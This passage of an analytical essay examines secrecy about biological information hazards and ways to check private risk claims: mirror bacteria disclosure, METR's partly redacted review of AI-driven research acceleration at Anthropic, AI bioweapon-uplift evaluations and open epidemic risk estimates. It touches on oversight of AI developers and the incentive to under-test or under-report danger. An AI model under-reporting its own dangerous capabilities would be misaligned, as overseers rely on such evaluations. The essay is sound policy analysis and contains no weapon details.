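Snyder-Beattie also wrote the Coefficient Giving post on catastrophic biological risk discussed earlier. In it he attributes more than 95% of the risk to pathogens that infect people rather than crops or the wider environment. Elsewhere he judges deliberate misuse much more likely to cause a catastrophe than an accident by a well-intentioned scientist, though he says this breakdown relies more on "vibes and heuristics". His team now shares some of its internal research, including unpolished work, on a public blog announced in *Introducing Defenses in Depth*.

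Specialists can evidently publish an overall estimate, say where they think the danger lies and defend a strategy without describing a weapon. But readers cannot work out the total risk from a breakdown of its sources. If 95% of the risk comes from pathogens that infect people, the total could be 3% or 0.003%.

### Critics inside the field

Montazeri's post criticized Open Philanthropy while it was funding her research. She said that it controlled, in practice, all of effective altruism's community-building in biosecurity, and that its staff were unusually cautious about information hazards and too busy for newcomers to learn their reasoning in conversation, let alone challenge it. Senior people disagreed about what was hazardous and could not always explain their judgments without spreading the hazardous information, so junior people deferred to conclusions they did not fully understand.

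A biosecurity researcher who read her draft described a "gospel" of approved interventions. Newcomers kept asking this researcher about working on either protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options. In the comments, someone who had chosen ultraviolet light said they had avoided technologies with more potential for misuse, partly because they were unsure how to handle the secrets, even though that work might have done more good. So secrecy can distort the priorities that Bakerlee and Alexanian say people can set without the details.

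Montazeri wanted clearer written guidance, a trusted person newcomers could text with questions, and a secure forum with controlled membership, but she was not asking for less caution.

*Bioinfohazards* argues that withholding information can also be physically dangerous. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student who, in 1972, mentioned an experiment that her laboratory was considering. Another scientist then warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, about dangers the laboratory had not fully thought through. If she had kept the plan secret, Berg might never have been warned. They also imagine a laboratory that hides how easily a microbe escapes, so that researchers elsewhere handle it too carelessly. Suppressing information can also backfire, for instance if people annoyed by strict rules set up a new discussion group with hardly any rules.

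In a reply to that post, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis said that information hazards were often, "perhaps usually", not the main reason for discretion. The field is politically sensitive and full of powerful interests, and a clumsy newcomer can discredit a good idea or alienate the people needed to carry it out. Commenting on Montazeri's post, the head of Effective Giving's biosecurity program similarly acknowledged that the organization could be much more open if it dealt with obstacles unrelated to hazards, such as the time it takes to write things up and worries about donors and public relations. These may be good reasons for discretion, but they are not evidence about whether a hidden threat is real. An outsider who hears only "information hazard" cannot tell which reason applies.

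Lewis also explained that a good biosecurity idea usually succeeds by winning over the relevant experts and building a coalition. That is hard if its advocates cannot give their reasons. Montazeri quotes someone who had spoken to a professor broadly sympathetic to longtermism. The professor could not understand how these researchers expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

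Other specialists are divided. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects views from established biosecurity experts. One wants less secrecy so that people can solve problems better, another wants more open discussion of threats, and a third stresses sensitive handling of information to support diplomacy. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a later post, calls for more people to work on biological risks from AI. In an exchange under it, one commenter agreed that caution about information hazards had "smothered" a lot of talent development. The commenter also thought that the money and excitement in AI probably did more to draw people to that field than the strength of the extinction argument.

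### The disputed backlash

Montazeri's post also quotes a mentor who said that advocating without giving full reasons was making others suspicious and "already leading to a backlash against EA in the biosecurity space". Thorstad quoted the claim in his series. A reader, Isaac Heron, found no examples of the backlash in Montazeri's post and asked what it consisted of.

Alexanian linked to some examples of what she preferred to call suspicion or criticism. One was a 2019 article in which the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos asked whether "splashy philanthropy" would make the field focus on the wrong risks. Another was Thorstad's own series, which repeats the claim and so is hardly independent evidence for it. She also pointed to critics of the argument that AI will help bioterrorists, and mentioned a wider worry about treating health as a matter of national security.

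Heron thought Lentzos's article was the right kind of example but doubted that it supported the mentor's point. As Heron understood it, Lentzos objected that the risks Open Philanthropy worried about were extremely unlikely in the near term. The funder could agree and still care about them, because it looks further ahead and gives more weight to rare disasters. That would be a disagreement about priorities, which disclosing a threat model would not necessarily settle. Heron also found experts who criticized the biologist Kevin Esvelt's advocacy on DNA synthesis, but none of these examples shows that secrecy caused the hostility, so that claim still rests on the word of Montazeri's unnamed mentor.

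## Checking a risk claim without publishing its dangerous details, in biology and in AI

Thorstad and the people who turned him away would have less to argue about if someone could check a private risk claim without spreading its dangerous details. Researchers have tried this in four ways: publishing a threat after years of private work, giving an outside reviewer access to the evidence, running public tests, and building risk estimates in the open. Much of the recent practice comes from AI companies, which also base risk claims on evidence they keep private.

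### Mirror bacteria: disclosure after a delay

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical synthetic microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The immune defenses of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2024, warned against creating them. The article had 38 authors and came with a 299-page technical report. Two of its authors later wrote in Think Global Health that scientists could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working toward them.

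The idea that mirror life could be dangerous has been public since at least 1992, when a team reported the first mirror-image protein and chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that ordinary life would have no defense against a mirror organism. Hardly anyone followed this up, according to Ornes's magazine feature on how the warning came about, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. At a meeting in February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund early work toward mirror bacteria. John Glass, who attended, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there.

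Open Philanthropy was investigating the same idea as a danger, after someone in its biosecurity group suggested it. In 2019 it began funding research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT that included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then put the argument to leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists, and none could refute it. From late 2023 a larger group of experts tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the British government and the United Nations. The article appeared nearly three years after Esvelt's conversation with Relman.

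The technical report gives two reasons for publicizing the risk. First, well-intentioned scientists were already working toward mirror bacteria and would probably have made them without a warning. Second, a warning gave attackers little they could use soon, because success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, and this left time to set up safeguards. The report does not present this as a general rule, and it notes that drawing attention to a threat may not always be the best way to reduce it.

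The episode is good evidence that a worry held in this circle can hold up under serious attempts to refute it. Some of the scientists who came to accept the worry had strong reasons to resist it. Glass had spent much of the previous 20 years working on synthetic cells, and Kate Adamala had shared the first National Science Foundation grant to explore mirror life.

Other scientists remain unconvinced. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin ranks the danger at about "position 382" on a list of possible harms to humanity. Some critics point out that the immune system already recognizes certain sugars in both left- and right-handed forms. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously tried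 to refute the core hypothesis. Ornes notes that predictions about mirror microbes are hard to verify without experiments. Still, a skeptic can now identify which step of the argument looks weak, which Thorstad could not do.

None of this shows whether the people who refused Thorstad were right, because the threat they had in mind may have been unrelated to mirror bacteria.

Delayed disclosure also makes specialists' worries look more reliable than they are, because specialists publish the ones that hold up and seem safe to discuss. A threat that a small group could carry out today would fail the technical report's second test and stay private. Outsiders don't know how many private worries specialists have examined and dropped. Coefficient Giving could publish that number without describing any of the worries. A private assurance deserves far more weight if half of such worries survive expert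 scrutiny than if one in fifty does.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

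Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

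Readers can conclude from this that a knowledgeable outsider saw much more than the public has and still found a large speed-up. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. A verdict on such evidence depends heavily on the reviewer's reasoning and judgment, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so readers have an estimate of the current speed but little evidence about whether it will last.

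The verdict is more credible if METR would also have reported a weak case, and its record suggests that it would. METR (2025) compared the full and redacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. But in May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that another of the company's reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and whose questions were too coarse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

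Access also let METR find a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that outsiders could not have detected from the public report. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

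The terms of access also affect how much readers can rely on an outside review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto weakens even published reviews, because readers can't know whether the company blocked others. The review also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access.

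On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full November report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a case against publishing commercial secrets does not justify refusing to show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Thorstad had made much the same proposal about a government agency.

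Biosecurity researchers could arrange reviews on METR's terms. A qualified reviewer could read a private threat model and then publish how convincing it was, whether its weak point was the biology or the attackers' motives, and how much the verdict depended on details the reviewer had to leave out. The public would learn roughly what Thorstad wanted to know without learning how to build a biological weapon.

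### Public tests

One complaint in 2023 was that claims about AI and bioweapons rested on Anthropic data that no outsider could see. In 2024, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, meaning it gave people slightly more help than the internet alone. That result did little to answer the complaint. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that the company had not fully reported the method or the statistical significance, and had not specified the sample size.

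Two other early studies described their methods better. RAND had 45 participants plan a mock attack in teams, some with a language model and some without, and OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 participants. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence at the time did not support the popular concern. They also noted that the studies measured access to information and planning, whereas an attacker would also need materials, laboratory skill and a way to carry out the attack. Their conclusion is now out of date because it concerned GPT-4-era models.

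By June 2025 companies were testing more, but outsiders still couldn't interpret many of the results. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed eight companies for the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg found no biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Models had reached or passed expert scores on most of the public question sets, but it was unclear what that meant for someone working in a real laboratory.

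Anthropic kept more secret about one of its tests than safety required. The company treated a fivefold improvement over an internet baseline of 25% as a sign of significant additional risk, which taken literally means a score of 125%. Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100%, so readers could not tell whether any model could reach the threshold. Ho and Berg accept that parts of a scoring guide might be hazardous, but the range of possible scores would hardly help an attacker. They concluded that the evaluations did not give strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards because nobody could rule out the danger.

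Laboratory trials address one of the main objections to these tests, that answering questions about biology is not the same as doing it. Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

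That is better evidence than a quiz score, and anyone can examine how the researchers got it. But it doesn't show that current models are harmless. The models in the trial are about a year and a half old, and AI has improved a great deal since. The trial also says little about people who already have laboratory training, and a trial of this size can miss an effect that would matter. If 10% of novices succeed unaided and 20% succeed with AI, a trial that split 153 people into two equal groups would detect that difference only about 40% of the time. Ho and Berg add that laboratory studies can overstate the risk, because they provide equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain, or understate it, because participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker might have.

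### Estimates built in the open

Even a perfect test of what an AI model can do would not show how likely an attack is. Righetti (2025) tries to connect the two in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The report models attacks in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. It starts with the number of people at different levels of training, then estimates what share could make a virus, what share of those would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would set off an epidemic.

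Righetti puts the current annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%. It rises to 1.0% if AI lets an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02–1.4% before the change and 0.15–13% after. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures assume no new safeguards.

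*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey on a broader question, the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median respondent did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that they already had. The experts' estimate fell back to 0.4% if the models had safeguards and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was mandatory.

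| Source | Event | Annual risk before the AI advance | Annual risk after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone-actor attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers, median | Epidemic from a lone-actor attack | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Survey of 46 experts, median | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The main advantage of an open model is that critics can find the number they disagree with. Righetti put a version online where readers can enter their own assumptions. The model multiplies its steps together, so someone who thinks attackers are ten times rarer gets a risk ten times lower. Specialists can also contribute without describing a threat. Righetti thanks Alexanian, Bakerlee, Esvelt and Lewis for discussions or comments, though readers can't tell how much anyone's private knowledge shaped the numbers.

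Both estimates are of epidemics, not human extinction. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, or about 0.03% of the world's population. A risk of 1.0% a year would produce about 0.74 epidemics on average by 2100. For this route alone to account for Ord's 1 in 30, about one such epidemic in 22 would have to become an existential catastrophe. Neither source includes an estimate of that share. Thorstad found this step from epidemic to existential catastrophe missing from Ord's chapter, and of the four approaches, only the work on mirror bacteria addresses it directly.

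### What follows for secrecy about AI

Thorstad's complaint is about biology, but others have made a similar point about AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She argues that this would help companies copy one another's safety methods, which they mostly learn about through public documents, and let scientists with no stake in faster development join the debate about standards. It would also let readers judge the evaluators, since a reviewer who publishes only a verdict may have done a poor job or been too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

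The case for redaction is also partly about safety. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. If rapid AI progress is itself dangerous, publishing a company's methods for speeding up research could make the danger worse. Without redaction, there might also be no review at all. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred the censored report to none, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest.

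The biosecurity researchers asked Thorstad to believe that a risk was high, so when they withheld their evidence, he could doubt them and carry on as before. But an AI company more often asks the public to believe that a risk is low enough for it to proceed. Ho and Berg point out that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings extra safety requirements. If outsiders ignore evidence they can't see, they should not accept the company's reassurance either, and it is up to the company to let someone check.

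Different reasons for secrecy also justify different degrees of it. A recipe for a weapon may need to stay with a handful of people. A training method that would help competitors can be shared with an evaluator or a parliamentary committee bound to confidentiality, though it might leak. The range of a test score can be published in the report. If a company labeled each redaction with its reason, readers could see how much of the missing evidence is dangerous and how much is only valuable to a rival.
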